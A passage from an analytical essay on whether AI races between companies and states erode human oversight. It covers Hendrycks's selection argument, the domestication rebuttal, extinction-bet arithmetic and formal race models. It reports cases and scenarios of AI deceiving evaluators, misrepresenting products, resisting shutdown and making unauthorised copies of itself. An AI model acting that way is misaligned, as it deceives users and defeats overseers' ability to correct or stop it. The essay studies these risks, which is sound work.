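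The chapter explains enfeeblement mainly by convenience, so, like the end of routine checks, it could happen under a monopoly too.

### One process for both

The third part of the chapter describes both races as natural selection, and it is the best evidence that Hendrycks saw the same pressure in both. He made the same argument in his earlier paper, where he wrote that the driving force would be competition, "be it economic or national". In the end, the AI systems themselves would win the race, so it would no longer matter whether the competitors were states or companies.

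The examples, though, come from business. Social media companies keep whichever algorithms hook their users and drop the rest, so the most addictive ones spread. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which also became convinced that it had to sell products. Hendrycks and his colleagues concluded that people have only "nominal influence" over which AIs succeed. They gave no example of an army spreading an AI system's traits by choosing that system over another.

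The social media example is a case of selection, but the other two are strategic choices. A change in how a company raises money also doesn't show whether its staff check their AI systems less.

The part of the chapter meant to unite business and war describes how AI spreads through markets and assumes that it spreads through armies in a similar way. That may be true, but the chapter does not show it.

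### Two stories about losing control

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside end their section on the military race with a story called "Automated Warfare". Their section on the corporate race has no story, but the section on evolution, which is meant to cover both races, ends with a story about business called "Autonomous Economy". Both stories are hypothetical, so they are not evidence of what will happen, but they show what the writers thought would remove people in each case.

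| | "Automated Warfare" | "Autonomous Economy" |
|---|---|---|
| **Why people start relying on AI** | It makes better military plans than officials do | It does simple jobs, such as drafting emails, faster and better |
| **Why they hand over more** | They fear a surprise attack that would leave no time to respond | It is convenient, then rivals save money with it, then business moves too fast to follow |
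| **What they know of the danger** | Leaders understand it and wish every country would automate less | People mostly fail to notice it |
| **What goes wrong with the AI** | One system detects an attack that isn't happening | AIs become deceptive, protect themselves and are hard to remove |
| **How quickly disaster comes** | Before anyone can find the cause | Gradually |
| **How it ends** | A war that devastates both sides | AIs displace people for good |

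The business and military stories begin in much the same way. The AI performs well, people trust it with more, and once everything speeds up they need AI just to keep pace. In the military story, too, people lose their role gradually, as leaders automate one link after another in the chain of command while insisting for years on keeping a "human in the loop". Only the final disaster is sudden. Up to that point, the stories support the idea that the same competitive pressure erodes oversight in both.

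The two arguments differ in what the AI does. In "Autonomous Economy", people copy the AIs that perform best and unwittingly spread deception and self-preservation along with the useful traits. "Automated Warfare" involves no such selection. The system that starts the war is retaliating, as its makers intended, against an attack it has wrongly detected, rather than acting selfishly.

Both stories involve competition, but they depend on different assumptions about AI. Someone could therefore reject every evolutionary step in Hendrycks's argument and still fear a flash war, or be confident that armies would never automate retaliation and still expect a slow loss of control in the economy.

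The military story is not obviously worse than the economic one. People die sooner in it and have less chance to react, but the war is over by the end, and the story leaves open whether the survivors could take back control. The economic story ends with AIs that nobody can switch off and that harm people while pursuing their own goals. If the worst case is the one in which humans lose oversight most completely and for longest, it is the economic story.

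### Working the bet on extinction

The strongest textual support for treating war as the worst case is a hypothetical calculation. Military leaders estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they refuse. Hendrycks and his colleagues wrote that rational leaders may accept the 10 per cent risk, since people often see a war as a struggle for survival.

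Hendrycks had used the same example in his earlier paper, with a 100 per cent chance of defeat. It was a minor point there, listed with overfishing and recessions in a passage on how individual choices can add up to results that nobody wants. In the later work it has its own section, headed "Actors May Risk Extinction Over Individual Defeat". War became more prominent in the argument, but the reasoning hardly changed.

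Whether the bet is rational depends on how bad the leaders think each outcome is. Let D be the loss from defeat, E the loss from extinction, and q the chance of losing the war even after automating. Leaders who refuse to automate expect a loss of 0.99D. If they automate, they expect a loss of 0.1E from extinction, plus 0.9qD from being defeated in the cases where extinction doesn't happen. They prefer to automate if

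0.1E + 0.9qD < 0.99D, which means E < (9.9 − 9q)D.

If automating guarantees victory, q is 0, and the bet makes sense to anyone who thinks extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. If automating gives only even odds of winning, perhaps because the enemy has automated too, q is 0.5 and the limit falls to 5.4. With the earlier paper's figure of 100 per cent, the limits are 10 and 5.5.

These limits are low. For a leader who cares equally about everyone alive and measures losses in lives, automating with even odds would be worthwhile only to prevent a defeat that would kill more than 18 per cent of humanity. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent. For a leader who cares only about the nation's own citizens, the threshold would be 18 per cent of those citizens. Poland lost close to that share in the war, about a sixth of its people. The bet is therefore plausible for leaders who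 ignore the deaths of foreigners and expect defeat to mean mass killing, but it would be absurd in a war over a disputed island or a change of government.

The calculation also treats a 10 per cent chance of losing control as a 10 per cent chance of extinction, as if losing control always led to extinction. If only half of these losses of control ended in extinction and the rest did no harm, the limit at even odds would rise from 5.4 to 10.3, and more leaders would take the bet.

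The limit is lower in peacetime. Suppose the automated weapons carry the same 10 per cent risk whether or not there is a war, and the chance of war is only one in ten. At even odds, the limit falls to 0.54, so leaders would automate only if they thought extinction was at most about half as bad as defeat. That could change if automating made an attack less likely, or if the AI was dangerous only once fighting began. Otherwise the calculation applies to a war that has started or is about to. The leaders in "Automated Warfare" hand over control during peacetime, so they must either think the risk is much smaller than 10 per cent or be very frightened.

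The bet looks even worse when both sides take it. Suppose extinction is three times as bad as defeat, and each state that automates adds a separate 10 per cent chance of extinction. If both sides make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the war. If only one automates, the other has a 99 per cent chance of losing. The table gives State A's expected loss, counting defeat as 1, so lower is better. These assumptions are only illustrative.

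| | State B holds back | State B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| **State A automates** | 0.31 | 0.98 |

States A and B each do better to automate, whatever the other does. When both automate, each has an expected loss of 0.98 instead of 0.50, and the chance of extinction is 19 per cent instead of zero. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as that of the two banks that drop their loan reviews, with higher stakes. But if both states thought extinction was more than 5.4 times as bad as defeat, neither would automate, even against a rival that already had.

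President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he believed that at the time, it shows that a government will knowingly run an enormous risk rather than give way to a rival. But a nuclear war in 1962 might not have killed everyone, and the two governments did find a way out, so the crisis supports the general idea better than it supports the figures.

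Hendrycks returned to the idea in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggested that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and share the worry.

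But a country that falls behind won't necessarily lose a war. If falling behind brought a 20 per cent chance of defeat and racing ahead brought none, racing would make sense only if officials thought extinction was less than twice as bad as defeat. They might race ahead anyway if they exaggerated the harm of falling behind or refused to believe in the risk of losing control.

### Would a company take the same bet?

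Bankruptcy does not seem bad enough to replace defeat in this calculation. When a company fails, its shareholders lose their investment and its managers look for other jobs, whereas extinction would kill the managers and everyone they know. The managers would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction to avoid near-certain bankruptcy only if they thought extinction was less than ten times as bad as losing the company.

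The answer changes if a founder thinks the risk of extinction is tiny. Suppose the founder puts it at 1 in 100,000 and expects that taking the risk would cut the chance of bankruptcy from 99 to 50 per cent. The bet then makes sense even if extinction would be 49,000 times as bad as bankruptcy. So a low estimate of the danger can lead a company to take the risk even without a great fear of failure. If companies disagree about the danger, the ones with the lowest estimates will go ahead, and some of those estimates will be too low.

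A company can also take the risk because it ignores most of the possible harm. In the Bhopal disaster, most of the dead were people who lived near the plant, not the managers who had cut its costs. The people in "Autonomous Economy" don't weigh the risk at all, because they don't notice what is happening.

Ignorance is only a partial explanation, however. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside pointed out that AI developers admit that future versions of their systems may lead to extinction. So developers, like military leaders, accept the risk knowingly, although the chapter gives a possible justification only for military leaders.

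Developers might also go ahead because they would keep the gains, while nearly all of the losses would fall on other people. One expert made this argument in a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds so that they could reconsider. The expert wrote that developers could make trillions of dollars by automating the economy, and that if their AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold them liable.

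States and companies could therefore accept the same danger for nearly opposite reasons. A state at war may understand how bad extinction would be and decide that defeat is almost as bad. A company could fear bankruptcy much less than that and still accept the danger, if it underestimates the risk or ignores the harm to other people. This is a problem for both readings, because a weaker fear of losing does not make companies safer, and states and companies are not simply under different amounts of the same pressure.

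### Other ways of sorting the risks

Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. One of these, "competitive dynamics", covers races between "AI developers or state-like actors" that lead them to release unsafe systems. Like the "AI Race" chapter, this category puts companies and states together. But the scheme treats much of the chapter's other material as separate from the risk of racing. It groups autonomous weapons with cyberattacks, puts chain reactions between AI systems and selection among them under "multi-agent risks", and places enfeeblement under the loss of human agency.

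The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as they were, and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
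| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |

This table does not separate business from war, because its first row includes races between states and its second includes criminals and terrorists who use AI as a weapon. The ranges also overlap. The experts expected precautions to cut the danger from competition by more than half, and the danger from weapons by rather less. This might mean that races are easier to restrain than weapons are to control, but Saeri and colleagues warned that their survey could not show why some estimates fell further than others.

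The figures also refer to something much milder than the end of humanity. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm to things like democracy. One expert complained that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year being out of work for a year would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The panel may have been unusually worried, since its members rated only the risks they knew about and people who study a danger tend to take it seriously. Only 68 of them claimed expertise in competitive dynamics.

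Their written comments bear more directly on the question. One expert expected AI companies to release products they knew to be dangerous, as car makers and chemical companies had done, and thought the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner might take the whole market. Another thought companies could cool their race quite easily, for example by setting up a jointly owned insurer to police safety standards, but was "less certain about the situation at the international level". These are two people's opinions, but the second suggests that even if nobody bets on extinction, rivalry between states may be more dangerous than rivalry between companies because it is harder to stop.

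Rendall and colleagues made that argument at greater length about a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In their view, the race carries three risks: a state may lose it, it may start a war, or everyone may lose control of the AI. They argued that a government can sometimes stop its own companies from cutting corners on safety, but no government has the authority to stop the two states from doing so.

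Rendall and colleagues took the danger of war seriously. A race would speed up military automation and might tempt some states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find it attractive. A state might also attack its rival's data centres to avoid being left behind. They had doubts about that, since both countries have nuclear weapons and their leaders may not believe in superintelligence until it exists.

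Losing control, which they thought could lead to extinction, doesn't require a war. A race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together. They wrote that "market competition or an arms race" could lead programmers to loosen the restraints on their AI. Like Hendrycks, they named business and military rivalry together when describing how people could lose control.

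They also doubted that the race between the two countries had begun. China did not appear to be racing, at least in public, and much of the lobbying for an American race came from the technology industry. If they are right, technology companies are the source of some of the fear that is supposed to make states more reckless than companies.

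## Would buyers and commanders select selfish AI?

Fear of a rival can make a company or a government hurry, but it doesn't determine what kind of AI they will choose. Hendrycks's argument requires rivalry to spread selfish systems in particular. In their *Philosophical Studies* paper *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks gives no good reason to expect this. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but regard these as a bare minimum that dog breeding meets just as well as evolution in the wild.

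Boudry and Friederich also use the word "selfish" more narrowly than Hendrycks, whose definition requires no intention. They reserve it for an AI that understands its own situation and wants to go on existing, whatever its designers want. Such an AI would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, so this kind of selfishness matters most for oversight.

### Blind and guided selection

Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose stricter conditions for evolution Hendrycks adopted, later proposed a way to describe how Darwinian a process is. Each axis of his "Darwinian space" stands for one feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves or how much their success depends on their own characteristics rather than luck. Textbook cases of natural selection cluster in one corner. Marginal cases lie further out. They include empires, which grow at one another's expense but have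 no offspring, and computer viruses that spread without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich place AI some distance from textbook cases of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so AI systems have mixed ancestry. Engineers also replace whole designs at once, while evolution in nature mostly proceeds by small changes. Neither difference is very reassuring. If one company finds a profitable but dangerous trick, its rivals can copy it within months, much faster than it would spread if designs passed only from parent to child.

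Selection can be more or less guided, and that difference matters here. In the wild, nobody chooses which animals breed, and an animal that looks after itself usually leaves more descendants than one that doesn't, while a breeder can favour any trait, including meekness. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switched from one meaning of "natural selection" to another partway through the argument. The minimal meaning, which covers breeding, is enough to show that selection acts on AI, but the prediction that AI will become selfish is based on what blind selection has done to animals.

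This criticism is largely right, but there is a middle ground between the two. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals with no plan to change the breed. A manager who renews the contract for whichever AI did best last year does something similar. The manager chooses on purpose, but may not know which other traits come with good results.

### Dogs, cats and GPT-4

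Boudry and Friederich judge whether a species is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. Dogs qualify because breeders decide which dogs have puppies. A dog that attacks a person is often killed or kept from breeding, so aggression towards people lowers a dog's fitness. But most house cats roam and choose their own mates, and biologists often regard their domestication as incomplete. When domesticated animals escape and breed by themselves, they go feral and are again subject to blind selection.

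By this test, AI was more thoroughly domesticated than cats when the two philosophers wrote. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by fighting off other language models and copying itself. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a plainer version of the argument, added that companies hurry to retrain a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave their spouse. Some users complain that the results are boring.

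Thousands of years of domestication haven't stopped dogs from biting or cattle from struggling at the slaughterhouse. Boudry attributes this to an instinct for self-preservation, inherited from wild ancestors, that breeders never fully removed. AI has no wild ancestors, which should make its developers' job easier. But language models learn from the writing of people who want to stay alive, so that instinct shapes what they learn too.

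### What buyers can see

Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial competition does not change the conclusion, because consumers help decide which products succeed and tend to prefer safe ones. Besides airlines, the paper's main example is nuclear power. It became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting its accidents and waste, although some critics had expected competition between operators to make reactors less safe.

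Consumer preference is a poor explanation for this, though, because a household cannot tell whether its electricity comes from a safe reactor or a dangerous one. Boudry credits the public's fear of radiation, which environmental groups encouraged, and thinks the resulting regulations became excessive. So the demand for safety reached the operators mainly through politics. The example shows that competition need not erode safety when somebody with power over the competitors requires them to be safe, but it is much weaker evidence about what buyers would achieve by themselves.

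El and Zou tuned language models to win over simulated audiences and also ran a small test with real people. Participants read pairs of product descriptions, one from a tuned model and one from the original, and picked the one that made them more likely to buy. They chose the tuned model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. But that model misrepresented products slightly more often, in 2.60 per cent of its sales pitches compared with 2.28 per cent before tuning.

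The test shows that a model can become both more persuasive and less honest without putting buyers off. It doesn't show that people liked the misleading pitches, since nearly all the pitches were accurate. In one example, a tuned model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the information it had received did not mention silicone, and a shopper reading the pitch could not have known this. El and Zou looked at two models and five kinds of bad behaviour, and in nine of the ten combinations the behaviour became more common after tuning. In the tenth, one model's social media posts contained less disinformation.

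People guided the selection in these experiments, and it still favoured a trait nobody had asked for. That counts against the idea that guided selection gives people what they want. But none of the models tried to preserve itself, so the results are not evidence of selfishness in the narrow sense.

Guided selection can do worse than blind selection when it relies on a faulty test. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models AI agents that choose their own variants by a faulty score. The agents keep improving on that score while their behaviour stays wrong. Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on actual results rather than the score. In this model, the right behaviour is whatever makes the population grow fastest, so blind selection would not necessarily be good for people.

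### What commanders want

Consumers don't choose a country's weapons, so Boudry makes a separate argument about states. In his view, states want powerful AI and might well order killer robots, but they don't want AI that might turn on its makers, for example by killing designers who were in its way. Even Russia or China would gain nothing from a system that ignored its programmers and pursued its own desires.

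Commanders might demand more loyalty from AI than consumers do, because an army may not survive a weapon that occasionally ignores instructions, while a shop can survive a chatbot that does. That possibility counts against treating war as the worst case for human oversight.

But an AI that is loyal to one side can still be dangerous. Breeders have selected some pit bulls and Rottweilers for aggression towards other animals, or towards people other than their handlers. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and that such dogs sometimes endanger even their owners. They conclude that the result depends entirely on what the breeder wants. An army that kept the most lethal AIs would have fully domesticated them, because it would control their reproduction.

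The danger that fighting dogs pose to their owners weakens the claim about states. A fighting dog has to attack readily but also know whom to leave alone, and a breeder who selects hard for aggression may neglect restraint. An army that wants loyal weapons would face the same problem. It would protect its own soldiers only if it tested for loyalty as thoroughly as for lethality.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined a more extreme case in *The Master Algorithm* (2015). An army that wants to breed the ultimate soldier builds "Robotic Park", a robot factory in a walled-off jungle. Millions of robots fight for control of the factory. The winners reproduce by programming its 3D printers, and the robots become smarter, faster and deadlier. Boudry and Friederich accept that a contest like this could produce AIs that seek dominance and resist anyone who tries to switch them off.

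In Robotic Park, the generals want good soldiers and never ask for disloyal robots, but they let combat determine which robots are copied. The army built the wall, but nobody controls reproduction inside it, so the robots are feral by the philosophers' own test. The story is therefore a counterexample to the claim that states will get loyal AI simply because they want it. States also have to choose a selection method that rewards loyalty.

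But an army would have little reason to choose this method. It could hold the fights in a simulation, decide for itself which winners to copy, and reject any robot that ignored an order to stop. It would probably have to be desperate or very careless to build the park instead. The same idea could be applied in business. If an investment firm let trading programs keep their profits and spend them on copies of themselves, the programs would compete to reproduce in much the same way. This would be far cheaper to set up than ten thousand square miles of armed robots and would look less alarming.

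### Does competition make the choice?

Hendrycks replies to the comparison with breeding that competition dictates what people choose, but this leaves open which traits competition rewards. Even if a general who expects to lose a war has to buy the most effective weapon available, that weapon need not be one that cares about its own survival. A buyer would normally consider that a defect, and a frightened general has even more reason than a relaxed one to avoid a weapon that might refuse a dangerous mission. Hendrycks expected selfish agents to be fitter, but Boudry and Friederich dispute that they would be when people decide which agents to run.

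Selfish traits could still spread if people failed to notice them, or if people liked them. Hendrycks's examples of selfish behaviour include AIs that are charming or funny, or that imitate dead relatives. People would grow attached to them and be outraged at any suggestion of destroying them. Boudry and Friederich discuss a similar case, the cocker spaniel. They wrote that there is nothing mysterious about people breeding dogs they find cute, even though one could describe the spaniel's genes as cleverly manipulating breeders with floppy ears.

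They are right that spaniels aren't scheming, but owners still find it very hard to have a beloved spaniel put down. A company or government would similarly find it hard to withdraw an AI that millions of people loved, and this would weaken oversight whether or not we called the AI selfish. The danger seems greater in consumer markets than in armies, which have less reason to buy weapons because people find them lovable.

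### When breeding goes wrong

The debate continued in 2026 after the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*, which considers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The difference is similar to that between domesticated and feral animals.

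In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses a small ecosystem that already exists. In Tierra, a simulated world, digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some have evolved into parasites, and others into parasites of those parasites. Researchers keep such experiments isolated from the outside world.

Everyone in this debate thinks an uncontrolled ecosystem of AIs would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close one is and whether breeding is safe. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarized the paper in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. It points out that farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect human control. Better wool, for example, doesn't help a sheep open a gate. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and people control sheep in large part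 because they have more of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new version of an AI plans 10 per cent better than the one before, but is one percentage point less likely to obey an order to stop. If the original obeys 99 per cent of the time, its tenth successor plans about 2.6 times as well and obeys 89 per cent of the time. A developer who refused to go below 95 per cent would have to stop after four new versions and would end up with an AI that plans only about 1.5 times as well as the original.

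A developer with no rivals might happily stop there, but a developer or army that expected a rival to continue to the tenth version might feel unable to. This supplies a step missing from Hendrycks's reply. Competition could make AI less controllable even if every buyer would prefer an obedient system, provided that making a system more obedient makes it less capable.

It is uncertain whether AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more useful. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, assert that it does, but they don't quantify the trade-off. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because chess programs can only play chess. His other evidence is more relevant. As language models have become more capable, they have also scored better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they behave as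 people intend, and companies have commercial reasons to improve those scores.

However, a good score may not be enough. Müller and colleagues argue that people can test complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders always worked this way, knowing nothing about genes. But such breeding sometimes goes wrong. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when dormant genes reactivated. The example fits their argument because the potatoes weren't selfish, but the potatoes were still dangerous. A hidden flaw in an AI model would also be present in every copy.

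Breeders can also disagree about what they want. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that no central authority controls the breeding of AI. Once a developer publishes a model's internal parameters, anyone can copy and modify the model. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and adversaries for the ability to attack. Boudry responds that medieval dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that a wide range of tastes makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

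Variety of this kind depends on breeders wanting different things. Medieval breeders wanted dogs for herding, hunting and company, so they produced many breeds. Rival armies, however, all want to win. As competition intensifies, its participants' demands may become more alike, so Boudry's argument is weakest in the situation that worries Hendrycks. Even then, the armies would agree on wanting effective weapons rather than selfish ones.

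Deception is harder to settle. Breeding can produce deceptive AI, but that doesn't give the AI a desire to survive. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI would hide its selfishness from breeders only if it was already selfish, so such deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. Boudry adds that a language model has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on deception. That may be true once training is finished, but during training developers strengthen whatever behaviour scores well, and in El and Zou's experiments this sometimes included misleading people. Harris's mathematical model likewise allowed deception to spread because it impressed evaluators, and the AI didn't need a motive in either case.

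### How AI might go feral

Feral AI may no longer be a remote possibility. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but an AI that can copy itself could start to evolve. Attempts to wipe it out might then make matters worse, because the surviving copies would be the ones best at escaping, just as antibiotics leave behind the most resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three researchers want people to have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI.

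Boudry also thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt down the feral ones. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites may be too comforting, since a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, while a sufficiently independent AI might not need people.

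Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modelled what happens as that dependence changes. In their model, natural selection can favour AI that helps people, even if helping slows its reproduction in the short term. This is because AIs that use the same technology may all fail together, and people may then restore the ones that helped them. Selection for helpful AI can disappear as AI becomes more autonomous, or if people lose their reasons for supporting helpful systems in particular. Even when it lasts, it may not favour enough help for humans to survive. The model supports the comparison with domestication only while AI systems depend on people to keep them going.

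Nobody has drawn a precise line between breeding and an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds, without which regulators could not tell when to step in. Boudry already supports one rule proposed by Müller's group, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### Obedient AI without oversight

Hendrycks concludes that AI systems will become selfish and that people will oversee them less. Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness blurs the difference between these outcomes, because it covers some AIs that merely make oversight harder. Under the narrower definition, either, both or neither could happen.

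| | People can still check, correct or stop it | People no longer can, or no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| **AI that does what its owners want** | A loan system whose decisions staff review | A missile-defence system that officers have told to fire without asking |
| **AI that puts its own survival first** | An AI that tries to avoid being switched off, but fails | An AI that nobody can switch off |

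Boudry and Friederich give reasons to doubt that competition will move AI from the top row to the bottom, but they say much less about whether it will move AI from left to right. Their test of domestication concerns which systems people will build and release next, while oversight also includes what people do about systems already in use. A company can fully control whether its AI has a successor and still let the current version make a million decisions that nobody checks.

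Successful domestication might even reduce oversight. A shepherd lets a well-trained dog work out of sight because it is obedient. In Hendrycks's central scenario, people stop checking the AI for much the same reason. The more reliably domestication produces helpful AI, the harder it will be to justify the cost of watching it.

Boudry concedes that developers in a race may be tempted to compromise on safety and release untested products. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, also warns against assuming that AI will behave like an evolved organism. So rejecting the idea of selfish AI is consistent with expecting people to give up control.

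The objection does make some losses of oversight less serious. If an AI doesn't care about its own survival, it won't resist when people start checking its work again. A bank could rehire its reviewers, although it would take on a cost its rivals had avoided, and by then few people might know how to do the job. A state could also reverse a decision to automate retaliation, but only before the system reacts to a false alarm.

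If Boudry and Friederich are right, the "Autonomous Economy" story in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* becomes much less likely. The "Automated Warfare" story does not, because commanders could reject every disloyal weapon they were offered and still end up with the system that starts the war in that story.

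## Do formal models of AI races show safety falling?

Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about what competition rewards, but neither built a model of it. In April 2023, soon after Hendrycks's paper came out, the economist Tyler Cowen published *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one.

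Cowen wanted a model to include two things. First, people will, at least early on, "reproduce and recommend those AIs that please them", as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor, and few people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can give AIs incentives, as employers do with staff they can't watch all day. Suppose the owner of a trading AI takes a fixed fee and lets the AI keep whatever else it earns. If the AI doesn't mind risk, it will put in exactly as much effort as the owner would want, because it bears all the gains and losses from that effort. If it dislikes risk, it will need a contract that exposes it to less risk, and it will then work a little less hard.

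Such a contract works only if the AI wants the payment and can't simply take it. It also can't cover a catastrophe, since no AI could pay for the damage. Cowen's point about pleasing people is stronger, and some later models include it. In Harris's model, people decide which AIs get computing power, but deception can still spread. In Lo and Zhao's, selection can favour helpful AI as long as the AI depends on people.

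In most formal models of AI races, the players are companies or states, AI is a dangerous technology with no aims of its own, and safety is usually a single number that each player chooses. These models can test Hendrycks's premise that competition overwhelms safety measures, but not the premise that selection makes AI selfish.

### Two teams racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

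A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

If e and µ both equal 1 and neither of two teams knows its own or its rival's skill, each wins half the time when both take full precautions, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.8 while the other takes full precautions, it wins 68 per cent of the time and its AI works in 80 per cent of those cases. Its expected payoff rises to 0.54, so each team has an incentive to lower its safety.

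Both teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where each expects 0.25. If A went down to 0.4, it would win almost 60 per cent of the time but expect only 0.238, because its AI would fail more often. If it went back up to 0.6, it would expect 0.243. So neither team changes its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The two banks were in the same position, except that the teams keep half of their precautions.

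The general rule comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting safety by a small amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the level of safety, so the gain is εse/µ. The loss is ε times the team's chance of winning anyway, which is 1/n with n teams. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

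Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. With µ equal to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

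The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

The players are called only "teams", and the paper recommends building trust "between nations and groups". Enmity is the obvious way to distinguish companies from states, since losing to a rival company is usually less serious than being conquered. Enmity also determined whether leaders took the earlier bet on extinction. With even odds of winning, they took it if extinction was less than 5.4 times as bad as defeat, which means an enmity above 1/5.4, or about 0.185.

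When nobody knows anyone's skill, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. It is 50 per cent for two states with enmity of 1, and 60 per cent for five companies with enmity of 0.5. War is therefore not necessarily the worst case in this model, even if states dislike losing twice as much as companies do.

Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

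### Short races and long ones

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose once and the race ends. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds among developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. This is closer to Hendrycks's argument, since practices spread by imitation even if no developer works out the best strategy. However, the developers in this model copy each other's approach to safety rather than AI designs.

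A safe developer spends resources on safety each round and works at normal speed. An unsafe one skips this and works faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Developers earn a small reward each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than anything else. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60 per cent chance of a setback. Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize and get it 1.5 times as fast, but they keep it only 40 per cent of the time, so each averages 0.3 of the prize over the same period, compared with 0.5 for a safe developer. Everyone would therefore be better off if everyone were safe.

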